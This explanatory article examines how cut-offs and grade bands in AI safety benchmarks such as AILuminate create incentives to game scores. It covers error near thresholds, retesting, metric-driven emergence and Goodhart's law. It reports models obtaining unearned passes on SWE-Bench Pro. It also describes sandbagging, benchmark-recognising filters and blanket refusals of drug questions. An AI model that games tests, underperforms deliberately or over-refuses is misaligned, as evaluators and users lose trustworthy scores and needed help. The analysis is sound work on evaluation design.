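# Optimisation pressure on thresholds and grade bands in AI safety evaluations

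## Scores, thresholds and grade bands in AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully, or whether it could help someone do serious harm. The evaluators give the system questions or tasks, judge each response and add up the judgements to get a score. Many people who rely on the result need a decision more than a score. A company, for example, wants to know whether to buy a chatbot, and a regulator wants to know whether a duty applies. So somebody draws lines across the scale to turn the score into a pass, a fail or a grade. Once sales, reputation or legal duties depend on which side of a line a result falls, developers have a reason to work on the result, and making the system safer is only one way to do that. This effort is called optimisation pressure, and it includes any work or search that goes into changing a score, whether people do it deliberately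 or an automatic training process does it without anyone intending it.

The *underlying score* is the continuous measurement from which grades are derived, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that break a safety standard. *True quality* is the property the score is meant to measure, here how safely the chatbot handles dangerous requests. The score estimates true quality with *measurement error*, which is partly random (repeating the test would give a slightly different number) and partly systematic (every repeat would be off in the same direction). A *threshold*, or cut-off, is a score at which the label or decision changes. A *band* is a range of scores that receive the same grade. *Gaming* means moving the score without a matching change in true quality.

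Even a perfect count of bad responses can be a poor estimate of true quality if the test differs from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed (143) rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response, although people use AI systems quite differently in settings where safety matters.

### How AILuminate turns responses into a grade

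AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons, a nonprofit association whose members include AI companies and academics, launched version 1.0 in December 2024. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) described the benchmark as mainly a measure of propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when someone asks it for something harmful.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 24,000 English prompts, written by contractors across twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, weapons capable of mass harm, and medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. Half of the prompts form a practice set for developers. The other half, 1,000 per hazard, form the official test, which MLCommons keeps hidden so that developers cannot fit their systems to it. Some prompts ask for harmful material outright, and others add a simple pretext,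 such as a claim to be a safety researcher.

An automated evaluator, which is a panel of language models, then labels each response as violating or not violating the standard. MLCommons trained some of these models further on responses that three human raters had labelled. It keeps the make-up of the panel secret too. A developer with a copy could use it to block every response the panel would label as violating, and so get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe.

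The underlying score is the violation rate:

S = (violating responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

For most grades, AILuminate divides this rate by the rate of a reference system to give a ratio, S\*. MLCommons uses the system with the second-lowest violation rate among those with fairly open licences and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) as the reference. At least two small open systems therefore always earn Good or better. The right-hand column below shows the scale for a hypothetical reference rate of 2%.

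| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S\* is at most 0.5 | above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | S\* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | above 1%, below 3% |
| Fair | S\* is at least 1.5 and below 3 | 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | S\* is 3 or more | 6% or more |

With that reference, systems at 1.1% and 2.9% are both rated Good, although the second gives more than two and a half times as many violating responses. A system at 3.1% is rated Fair, but over 12,000 prompts it gives just 24 more violating responses than the system at 2.9%.

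Bands this wide give many systems the same grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists fifteen systems in the first English results, of which eight were graded Good, four Very Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent.

Because the scale is relative, a grade can also change when the tested system does not. Suppose a better small model comes out and the reference rate falls from 2% to 1.9%. The system at 2.9% now has a ratio of 1.53 and drops from Good to Fair. If the reference rate falls to 1%, the system at 3.1% drops from Fair to Poor. Ghosh and colleagues intended something like this, because they expected the reference to improve over time and raise the general expectation of safety. But a reader comparing grades from two different years cannot tell from the grades alone whether the system got worse or the reference changed.

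MLCommons has also changed the scale. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports thresholds for the worst ratings at two and four times the reference, whereas version 1.0 sets them at 1.5 and three times. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion test that uses prompts designed to defeat a system's safeguards. The test keeps the five bands of version 1.0 but raises the size limit for a reference candidate to 31 billion parameters.

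It is also somewhat unclear what the grades mean to the people who read them. The MLCommons FAQ describes Good in one place as a "competitive level of safety" and in another as the "minimum acceptable level". If Good is the minimum, the line between Fair and Good is a pass mark and matters far more than the line between Good and Very Good. Buyers and regulators, rather than the formula, determine which line has consequences when they decide what they will accept.

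### Measurement error near a line

Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of error. The prompts are a sample from an endless number of possible prompts, a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and the evaluator makes mistakes. They consider evaluator mistakes the largest source, and they acknowledge that the error around a result can span more than one grade.

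In the example above, sampling error alone can leave it unclear which side of a threshold a system falls on. If the 12,000 prompts count as independent draws, a measured rate of 2.9% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.6% to 3.2% and includes the 3% threshold. The grades for single hazards rest on only 1,000 prompts each. With that sample size, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with true rates from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

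Evaluator error works differently, because it is partly systematic. Let *p* be the true share of violating responses, *m* the share of those that the evaluator misses, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Most responses from modern chatbots are safe, so (1 − *p*) is close to one and even a small *f* adds a good deal to the measured rate. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the AILuminate evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it flags many safe responses. They argue that the same bias affects the reference system, so grading other systems relative to it removes much of the bias's effect on the grades.

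It removes some of it. Take an evaluator that misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and a reference whose true rate is 2%. A system with a true rate of 1% deserves Very Good, since its true ratio is 0.5. But the evaluator measures 1.89% for the system and 2.78% for the reference, a ratio of 0.68, and the grade comes out as Good. At the other end, a system with a true rate of 6.5% deserves Poor and gets Fair, with a measured ratio of 2.44. False alarms add nearly the same amount to everyone's rate and so pull every ratio towards one, which is the middle of the Good band. The line for Excellent has no reference to soften the error at all: under this evaluator, a chatbot that never once violated the standard would measure 1%, ten times the limit. (The error rates here are invented. The effect does not depend on the exact values.)

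The error also varies with the kind of response. Maple and colleagues checked their evaluator against human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The 37.9% figure cannot hold for the whole test, because an evaluator that flagged that share of all safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, whatever the systems did, and the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. Presumably the responses that people labelled were harder to judge than average. Maple and colleagues also warn that the error may differ between systems. Comparing a system with the reference cannot cancel any part of the error that differs between the two.

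If a system is in the middle of a band, a moderate error in either direction won't change its grade. If its long-run measured rate is right at a cutoff, repeated evaluations will place it on each side about equally often.

### Why institutions use bands

Institutions have practical reasons to assign a band as well as publish the violation rate with its margin of error, even though the band discards much of that information.

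Bands are easier to read than percentages, since few people in a procurement department could say whether 2.9% is a lot. Ghosh and colleagues wanted one top-level grade so that people without technical training could answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that is meant to condense the results further into a risk label for executives and procurement departments.

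Setting grade bands also requires someone to decide how many violations are too many, and other people can then see that decision and dispute it. When an evaluation reports only a rate, each reader can decide differently or put off deciding.

An institution can also set a limit before it sees any results. If the limit is published in advance, a developer whose system scores just above it cannot easily claim that it was meant to be higher, and an evaluator cannot quietly move it for a favoured client. AILuminate provides only part of this protection, because it fixes the multiples of the reference rate but lets the rate itself change.

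Maple and colleagues add a more technical argument for grades. Their evaluator was too inaccurate for anyone to treat its absolute rates as precise, but they judged it stable enough to support relative grades. A coarse grade implies less precision than a figure with two decimals, but it still implies complete precision at the boundaries between grades.

### Two directions of pressure

MLCommons encourages organisations to use AILuminate results when they assess vendors, so a better safety grade can bring a developer customers. The developer gains this benefit when its system crosses into a better band.

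A dangerous-capability test can reverse the incentive to score high. Such a test measures what a model could do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a protected network. Some developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they say stronger safeguards are required. A high score then brings burdens such as tighter security or a later release, so the developer may gain by scoring low. Deliberate underperformance of this kind, by a model or by the people who test it, is called *sandbagging*. The incentive to score low is not uniform, because the same skills can be a selling point. Companies that defend networks, for example, will pay for a model that is good at finding security flaws.

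Safety benchmarks and capability tests have to treat refusals differently. A chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents rightly gets a lower violation rate on a safety benchmark, because declining is the behaviour under test. On a capability test, the same refusal lowers the score even though the model still has the knowledge, and a user who gets round the refusal can reach it. Capability testers therefore need *elicitation*, the work of drawing out the best performance a model can give. Unexpectedly good results on a safety benchmark deserve a second look, as do unexpectedly weak results on a capability test.

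### Who applies the pressure

The most obvious party is the developer's staff, who choose which version of a model to enter, how to configure it and what to practise on. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a statement about Meta's Llama 4 from Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters and, according to Arena, should have made that clearer. Arena attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy. Arena measures popularity, not safety, but a developer's staff make the same choices when they enter a model in a safety benchmark.

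Training can apply pressure without any such choice. The prompts for many benchmarks are public, and MLCommons (2026) observes that even developers with rules against training on test data struggle to keep it out of the enormous datasets they now use. A model that has seen the test may score well from memory. Training that directly rewards a high score applies more pressure, because it strengthens whatever raises the score, including habits unrelated to safety.

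The model itself can also look for an unearned pass during the test. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined such passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. It counted 36 of 49 apparent passes by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as violations, against 4 of 36 for the later Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the counts were 71 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are for coding tasks and do not carry over to safety tests, but the drop between successive models suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour.

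An evaluator that wants clients also has some reason to keep developers content, through a lenient threshold or a generous reading of the rules. The MLCommons assurance programme plans to offer developers practice tests while they tune a model and official tests afterwards, and its backers include Google and Microsoft, whose models AILuminate has graded. MLCommons replies that its directors owe their duty to the organisation's mission, that an open process defines the tests and outside suppliers write the prompts, and that there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. That argument is reasonable for the long term, but a developer with a release date and a result just over the threshold also has a short-term incentive.

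## How a cut-off changes incentives and magnifies small differences

Suppose an insurer raises a developer's premium by $10,000 for every tenth of a percentage point by which its chatbot's violation rate exceeds 3%. A developer at 3.1% pays $10,000 extra and a developer at 3.2% pays $20,000. This threshold is a *kink*, where the price of a further violation changes but the total bill doesn't jump. Now suppose that a large customer buys only from developers at 3% or less. A developer at 3.1% loses the whole contract, just as it would at 5%. This threshold is a *notch*, where the payoff itself jumps. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2020) describes a kink as a change in the slope of a schedule of incentives and a notch as a change in its intercept.

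Grade bands become notches once grades have consequences. This creates a *cliff effect*, in which a small change in score greatly changes what happens to the developer.

### What one more point is worth

In a simple model, a system of true quality *q* takes a test on which higher scores are better (for violation rates, the signs are reversed). Its score equals *q* plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The developer wins a prize worth *B* if the score reaches the threshold *t*, and nothing otherwise.

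The system passes when the error is at least *t* − *q*. The chance of that is Φ((*q* − *t*)/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. So

expected prize = *B* · Φ((*q* − *t*)/σ)

Differentiating with respect to *q* gives the value of a small improvement, per unit of quality:

gain per unit = (*B*/σ) · φ((*q* − *t*)/σ)

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. It peaks at 0.399 when *z* is zero, where true quality equals the threshold. The table shows the gain per point at several distances from the threshold, for three levels of test error.

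| Distance from the threshold | σ = 1 point | σ = 2 points | σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.40*B* | 0.20*B* | 0.10*B* |
| 2 points | 0.054*B* | 0.12*B* | 0.088*B* |
| 4 points | 0.0001*B* | 0.027*B* | 0.060*B* |
| 6 points | almost nothing | 0.0022*B* | 0.032*B* |

When σ is 2 points, an extra point of quality is worth about 0.2*B* at the cut-off and about one-ninetieth as much six points below it. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the same is true six points above. A developer with a very safe system therefore gains as little from improving it as a developer with a very unsafe one, even if an extra point would benefit users equally in both cases.

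A more precise test makes this worse because it concentrates the incentive near the threshold. The gains across the whole range of quality always add up to *B*, whatever σ is. Halving σ from 2 points to 1 doubles the value of an extra point at the threshold, but four points away it cuts that value from 0.027*B* to about 0.0001*B*. A noisier test spreads the incentive more widely, but it also makes who gets the prize depend more on luck.

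If a developer adds *g* points by gaming, its chance of passing becomes Φ((*q* + *g* − *t*)/σ). A point gained by gaming therefore raises that chance as much as a point of *q* gained honestly, so a developer who cares only about the prize will pursue whichever takes fewer resources.

The gain per point describes a small improvement, but the developer of a very weak system can also make a large one. Suppose each point costs 0.05*B* and σ is 2. If a developer six points short buys two points, it pays 0.1*B* and its chance of passing rises only from 0.1% to 2.3%, which isn't worth the cost. If it buys nine points, it pays 0.45*B* and its chance rises to 93%, which is worth it. Developers will therefore neglect very weak systems only if something rules out the large improvement, such as a fixed budget, a release date or rising costs. If developers can buy at most two points, the same spending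 helps a developer one point short far more, raising its chance from 31% to 69%.

Schools have limits of this kind because teachers have only so many hours. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms that judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard: a district programme in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind law in 2002. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged. The standard was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near the standard that applied to them. In slides on the paper, Neal and Schanzenbach also quote a press account of a school where staff were told to cross off the pupils who would never pass, then those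 who would pass if they took the test the next day, and work on the rest. The account covers both ends of the range, but it is one anecdote, and the test-score evidence is firmer for the bottom end.

A chatbot may get a separate grade for each of twelve hazards. If only the grades matter, its developer does best to work on the hazards just short of a better band and leave alone those in the middle of a bad band.

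### Misgrading near the line

The same curve that concentrates effort also determines how often a test gives the wrong grade. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and a system earns Good if it gives at most 30 violating responses. Treat the prompts as independent draws and, generously, assume that the evaluator labels every response correctly. The number of violations then follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

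| True violation rate | Expected violations | Chance of Good or better | Chance of a lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 25 | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| 3% | 30 | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 3.5% | 35 | 22.2% | 77.8% |

A system with a true rate of 2.5% should be graded Good but misses that grade about one time in seven, while a system at 3.5% gets the grade more than one time in five when it should not.

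Each row is half a percentage point worse than the row above, but going from 2% to 2.5% lowers the chance of a Good by 12 percentage points, while going from 2.5% to 3% lowers it by 32. A buyer who sees only the grades will also sometimes rank two systems in the wrong order. If a system at 3% and a system at 3.5% each take the test once, the worse system gets the better grade about 10% of the time.

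Using more prompts makes grades much more reliable, except for systems at or very near the line. With 12,000 prompts and a limit of 360, a system at 2.5% almost never misses Good, and a system at 3.5% gets it less than 0.2% of the time. A system at 2.9% still misses about a quarter of the time, and one at 3% misses nearly half the time. The larger test also cuts σ from about 0.54 percentage points to 0.16, so a small improvement at the line raises the chance of getting Good by about three and a half times as much as before. This gives a developer near the line a much stronger incentive to seek small improvements.

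These odds are for a single attempt, and a developer who can repeat the test and keep the best result is more likely to pass. An unsafe system that passes usually harms a buyer more than a safe one that fails. An evaluator can pass fewer unsafe systems by setting the limit below 30 violations, but will then fail more safe ones. The gap between the stricter limit and 30 is called a *guard band*.

### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

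Single questions also have a threshold when answers are scored only as right or wrong. This can distort how fast a capability seems to grow, which matters to anyone who relies on a test for early warning of a dangerous capability.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps in performance came from how researchers scored the answers.

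Their argument starts from tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model produces one at a time. Suppose a task needs *L* correct tokens in a row, as in adding two long numbers, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If mistakes are independent (they aren't quite, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit), then

chance of a fully correct answer = *p*^*L*

expected number of wrong tokens = *L*(1 − *p*)

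Suppose a model has an independent probability *p* of getting each token right in a ten-token answer. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 5 to 1, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and then 34.9%. On a chart of that share, the model seems unable to do the task at all and then suddenly able to.

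Small test sets add to the impression, because a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they kept the models' answers fixed and counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the jump turned into a gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing metric and added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed a list of emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claims relied on one of two metrics that give full credit or none.

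In the experiment closest to a safety threshold, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to compress and rebuild images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the same networks by the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off. For some cut-offs, the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images quite suddenly as they grew.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the reported ability of a model of size *s* as the probability that a continuous score *Z* exceeds a threshold τ:

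*A*(*s*) = P(*Z*(*s*) > τ)

This is the chance of passing derived above, with model size in place of the developer's effort. The slope is steepest at the threshold for the same reason. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves the related result that a metric with a threshold jumps when the underlying score crosses it, however small the steps in which that score rises. It also shows that requiring all *k* parts of an answer to be right delays the visible jump by a factor of *k*^(1/α) in scale, where α describes how quickly errors shrink as models grow. If α were one half, a model would need to be 16 times as large to reach the same accuracy on a four-part answer as on a one-part answer.

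Later work found that some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures, one of which was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. All three measures stayed flat until the pre-training loss (the model's average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, and finds that the timing of the rise is partly random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. This is compatible with the original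 paper, which stated that it did not rule out real emergent abilities.

Both findings imply that a row of zeros on an all-or-nothing test of a dangerous capability is weak evidence that a model is far from having it. Progress may be steady but not show up in the metric, or it may really come suddenly. A continuous score can help reveal steady progress, but it doesn't help predict a sudden jump.

All-or-nothing scoring sometimes describes the harm accurately. An attack on a computer network with nine correct steps out of ten may achieve nothing, so the danger to the victim jumps when the tenth step works. It therefore makes sense to report the pass rate, along with a partial score, which might change before the pass rate does.

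*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the choice of metric alone can determine whether weaker models seem to be catching up with the leaders or falling further behind. A threshold makes two developers look equal while both are below it, far apart when only one has crossed it, and equal again when both have.

### The theoretical case for coarse grades

Economists have found conditions under which coarse grades are better than exact scores, even though grade bands seem to discard information and distort effort. One argument concerns effort, and another concerns who agrees to take the test.

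*Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) finds that broad grades such as A, B and C often motivate students better than exact marks when the students care mainly about their rank in the class.

Suppose a strong student scores 70 to 80 without working and 80 to 90 with work, while a weak student scores 50 to 60 without working and 60 to 70 with work. If the teacher publishes exact marks, the strong student comes first whatever either of them does, so neither has a reason to work. If the teacher instead publishes only letter grades, with an A starting at 85 and a B at 65, both have a reason to work. The strong student must work to have a chance of an A, and otherwise risks a tie with the weak student at B. The weak student must work to have a chance of that tie.

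This fits the earlier derivation because rank is also a cut-off, placed at the rival's score. In the example, each student is too far from the other's score to be motivated by it. Grades add cut-offs that the students can reach. An A should also be hard to get. An earlier version of *Grading Exams* found that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are top-quality students.

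The argument applies only partly to AI safety. Developers compete for customers, so rank probably matters to them. But the public cares about the amount of harm and would not be reassured by a close race between unsafe systems. The model also assumes that students put their effort into what the teacher wants. Coarse grades may well make developers try harder, but some of that extra effort can go into raising the score without improving safety.

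In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) explain why many nonprofit certifiers that want to inform the public measure quality finely but publish only a pass. They argue that certification is often voluntary, and a mediocre firm won't pay for a certificate that reveals it is mediocre. If the certificate shows only a pass, that firm shares the label with better firms and has more reason to apply.

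Their simplest example has firms whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm knows its own quality. A firm's payoff is the quality buyers expect of it, minus the cost of certification (0.4 here) if the firm applies for it.

With exact grades, a firm of quality *x* gets *x* minus the 0.4 cost if it applies. If every firm below *x* stays out, buyers expect quality *x*/2 from an uncertified firm. The two payoffs are equal when *x* is 0.8, so only the top fifth of firms apply and buyers learn almost nothing about the rest. With a pass mark of 0.5, buyers expect 0.75 from a certified firm and 0.25 from an uncertified one. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost, so the whole top half applies.

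A mixed scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading, does better still. The certifier gives a plain pass to scores from 0.4 to 0.8 and publishes exact scores above 0.8. The table compares the schemes by the average squared error in buyers' beliefs.

| Scheme | Firms that apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | top 50% | 0.021 |
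| Pass from 0.4, exact scores above 0.8 | top 60% | 0.011 |

In this example, a plain pass has an advantage over exact grades only when certification is expensive. At a cost of 0.1, exact grades give an error of 0.0007, and a plain pass gives an error about 30 times larger. The two errors are equal at a cost of roughly 0.31, nearly a third of the range of quality. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove more generally that exact grading is never the best scheme when certification costs something. But at low costs, the best scheme pools only a small group of firms near the bottom and reports the rest exactly.

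They also prove that some form of pass-fail or honours grading is always best when buyers expect the same range of quality from every firm. Several letter grades can be better when buyers already expect more of some firms than of others, because a grade that would lower buyers' opinion of a well-regarded firm can still raise their opinion of an obscure one. This is perhaps the theory's best argument for a scale like AILuminate's, which has to cover both large companies' models and small open models.

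Harbaugh and Rasmusen's data on environmental labels fit the theory. Of 174 voluntary labels in developed countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. The theory supports coarse grades for a voluntary safety benchmark and fine grades for a test the law requires. It also supports fine grades where the evaluator doesn't need the developer's cooperation, as when anyone can buy access to a chatbot and test it. It doesn't support the common argument that exact numbers confuse people. They cite a review by the US Federal Trade Commission, which considered replacing the exact figures on its mandatory energy labels with stars and found that consumers learned most from exact energy costs.

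A certifier may also choose a coarse scale out of self-interest. In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor attribute the coarseness of credit ratings to the agencies' pursuit of revenue, although in their model it may still benefit society on balance. In an older model that Harbaugh and Rasmusen discuss, a profit-maximising certifier passes everyone except the very worst so that it can collect a fee from nearly everyone. A buyer cannot tell from a coarse scale alone whether the certifier chose it for the public's benefit or its own.

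Several assumptions in *Coarse Grades* fit AI safety badly. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier measures quality perfectly, so a firm below the line knows it would fail and does not apply. Real tests have error, so a firm just below the line has a fair chance of passing, as the system at 3.5% does in the example with 1,000 prompts, and may apply.

They also treat an overestimate of quality as no worse than an underestimate of the same size. With a pass mark of 0.5, buyers overestimate a firm at 0.51 by 0.24 and underestimate a firm at 0.99 by the same amount. If quality means safety, overestimating the firm at 0.51 is the more dangerous mistake. Honours grading gives exact scores for the safest systems and hides the differences among those that only just passed, while a safety regulator would probably want the opposite.

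Harbaugh and Rasmusen treat each firm's quality as fixed. In their model, a firm can decide whether to apply but cannot change its score, so every firm that passes has the quality the standard requires.

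## Goodhart's law when the target is a line to be crossed

Real developers can change their scores, and a score may lose its link with true quality once people work on it. This tendency is usually called Goodhart's law. It comes from monetary policy in the early 1970s, when central banks began to steer the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, he describes the remark as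 a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

Part of what Goodhart saw may have been luck. If a bank picks a relationship for its stable record, that record is probably partly luck, so the relationship would tend to look worse afterwards even if nobody put pressure on it. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns relationships that are real but depend heavily on the institutions of their time.

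Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the American social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart did. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In safety testing, an example of this distortion would be a safety team that spends its year on a benchmark's prompts and has no time left to look for new hazards. Ravitch (2012), in *What Is Campbell's Law?*, also quotes Campbell's remark that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching.

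The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was a grade band, the 2.1, which is the second-highest class of degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

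### Four ways a score loses its link with quality

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Their basic case already uses a threshold. A regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a proxy *M*, and permits any state of the world in which *M* is at least *c*.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from measurement error. If *M* equals *G* plus random noise, a regulator who selects for high *M* also selects for favourable noise. Suppose the true violation rates of the chatbots in a test average 4%, with a spread about equal to that of the test's error, and both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the true rate for a chatbot that measures 3% is then 3.5%, so a chatbot that scores exactly at a 3% limit probably exceeds it. An evaluator who knows both spreads can correct for this, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly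 describes the regressional form as seemingly the easiest to beat. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that such error is unavoidable and beside the point of the law, but a developer can still exploit it by having a chatbot retested.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been an approximation that worked only for mid-range scores, or it may change at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. In the ordinary range, a chatbot that refuses more of the dangerous requests is safer. To cut a chatbot's violation rate from 1% to the 0.1% that AILuminate requires for Excellent, a developer might make it refuse every question that mentions drugs. It would then refuse to help a parent whose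 child has swallowed some pills, and the violation rate would not count that harm.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when somebody changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimising an imperfect learned reward, illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers may be both long and good, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. AILuminate counts medical advice without a disclaimer as a violation. Careful training might produce both sound advice and disclaimers, but a developer with a 3.3% violation rate could get below 3% by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer without improving the advice.

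In *adversarial Goodhart*, another party with its own goals causes the collapse. A developer who wants a contract could train a filter to recognise the benchmark's style of prompt and refuse only those prompts. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect when the regulator's incentive creates the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The language model can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes experiments that were not expected to capture this, because the models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately. The unearned passes that recent coding models obtained on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that some models are now capable of it.

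*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the four forms of Goodhart's law as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". To identify the cause of a suspiciously good score, an evaluator needs separate evidence of selection, extrapolation, intervention or manipulation.

### Telling improvement from gaming, narrow training and luck

A chatbot that measured 3.5% last month and measures 2.8% today may have become safer. Its developer may also have trained it on the narrow content of the test, gamed the test, or simply had a good draw. Retests can separate some of these explanations:

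| Explanation | New prompts in the same style | The same hazards in other styles or in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | rate stays low | rate stays low |
| Training on the test's narrow content | rate stays low | rate rises where the training doesn't carry over |
| Memorised answers to the prompts | rate returns to about 3.5% | no improvement |
| A filter that recognises the test's style | rate stays low | no improvement |
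| Luck | rate returns to about 3.5% on average | no improvement |

Unlike gaming, narrow training does improve something. A chatbot that has learned to refuse single English questions about explosives is safer for those questions, though it may still answer when a user spreads the request over a long conversation. A buyer who treats the score as evidence about the long conversation too is making a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The pupils' scores on two tests may rise while the correlation between the scores falls, but the pupils are not necessarily worse off.

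An evaluator can't distinguish narrow training from a filter by testing new prompts in the same style, since both keep the rate low. The evaluator has to make the same harmful request in ordinary words.

### Selecting on luck by repeating the test

A developer can benefit from luck deliberately by testing several times and reporting only the best result. Take the 1,000-prompt test again, with a limit of 30 violations and perfect labelling. If a chatbot has a chance *P* of passing once, and each attempt uses a fresh and independent set of prompts, then

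chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *P*)^*k*

For a true rate of 3.5%, *P* is 22.25%, so five attempts give 1 − 0.7775⁵, or 71.6%.

| True violation rate | One attempt | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 86.6% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 98.1% | above 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 22.2% | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| 4% | 5.8% | 25.8% | 45.0% |

For the chatbot with a 3.5% violation rate, the best of five results averages about 28 violations, which looks like a comfortable pass. A developer who stops at the first pass needs about four and a half attempts on average.

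Retakes also let good systems pass after an unlucky failure, but they make a pass much less informative. Suppose half the chatbots on the market have a true rate of 2.5% and the other half 3.5%. If each is tested once, 20% of those that pass have a true rate over the limit. If every developer takes the best of five attempts, 42% do, not far below the 50% that a buyer would get by ignoring the test.

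Repeating the test on the same 1,000 prompts helps the developer less, because the chatbot's answers vary at random but any luck in the choice of prompts stays the same. The chance of passing within five attempts is then between 22% and 72%. A developer can also test five slightly different versions that are equally unsafe. A loan officer who re-enters an application until the scorecard approves it gains in the same way, as does a developer who tries several private versions on a leaderboard. Limiting the number of attempts is the obvious response.

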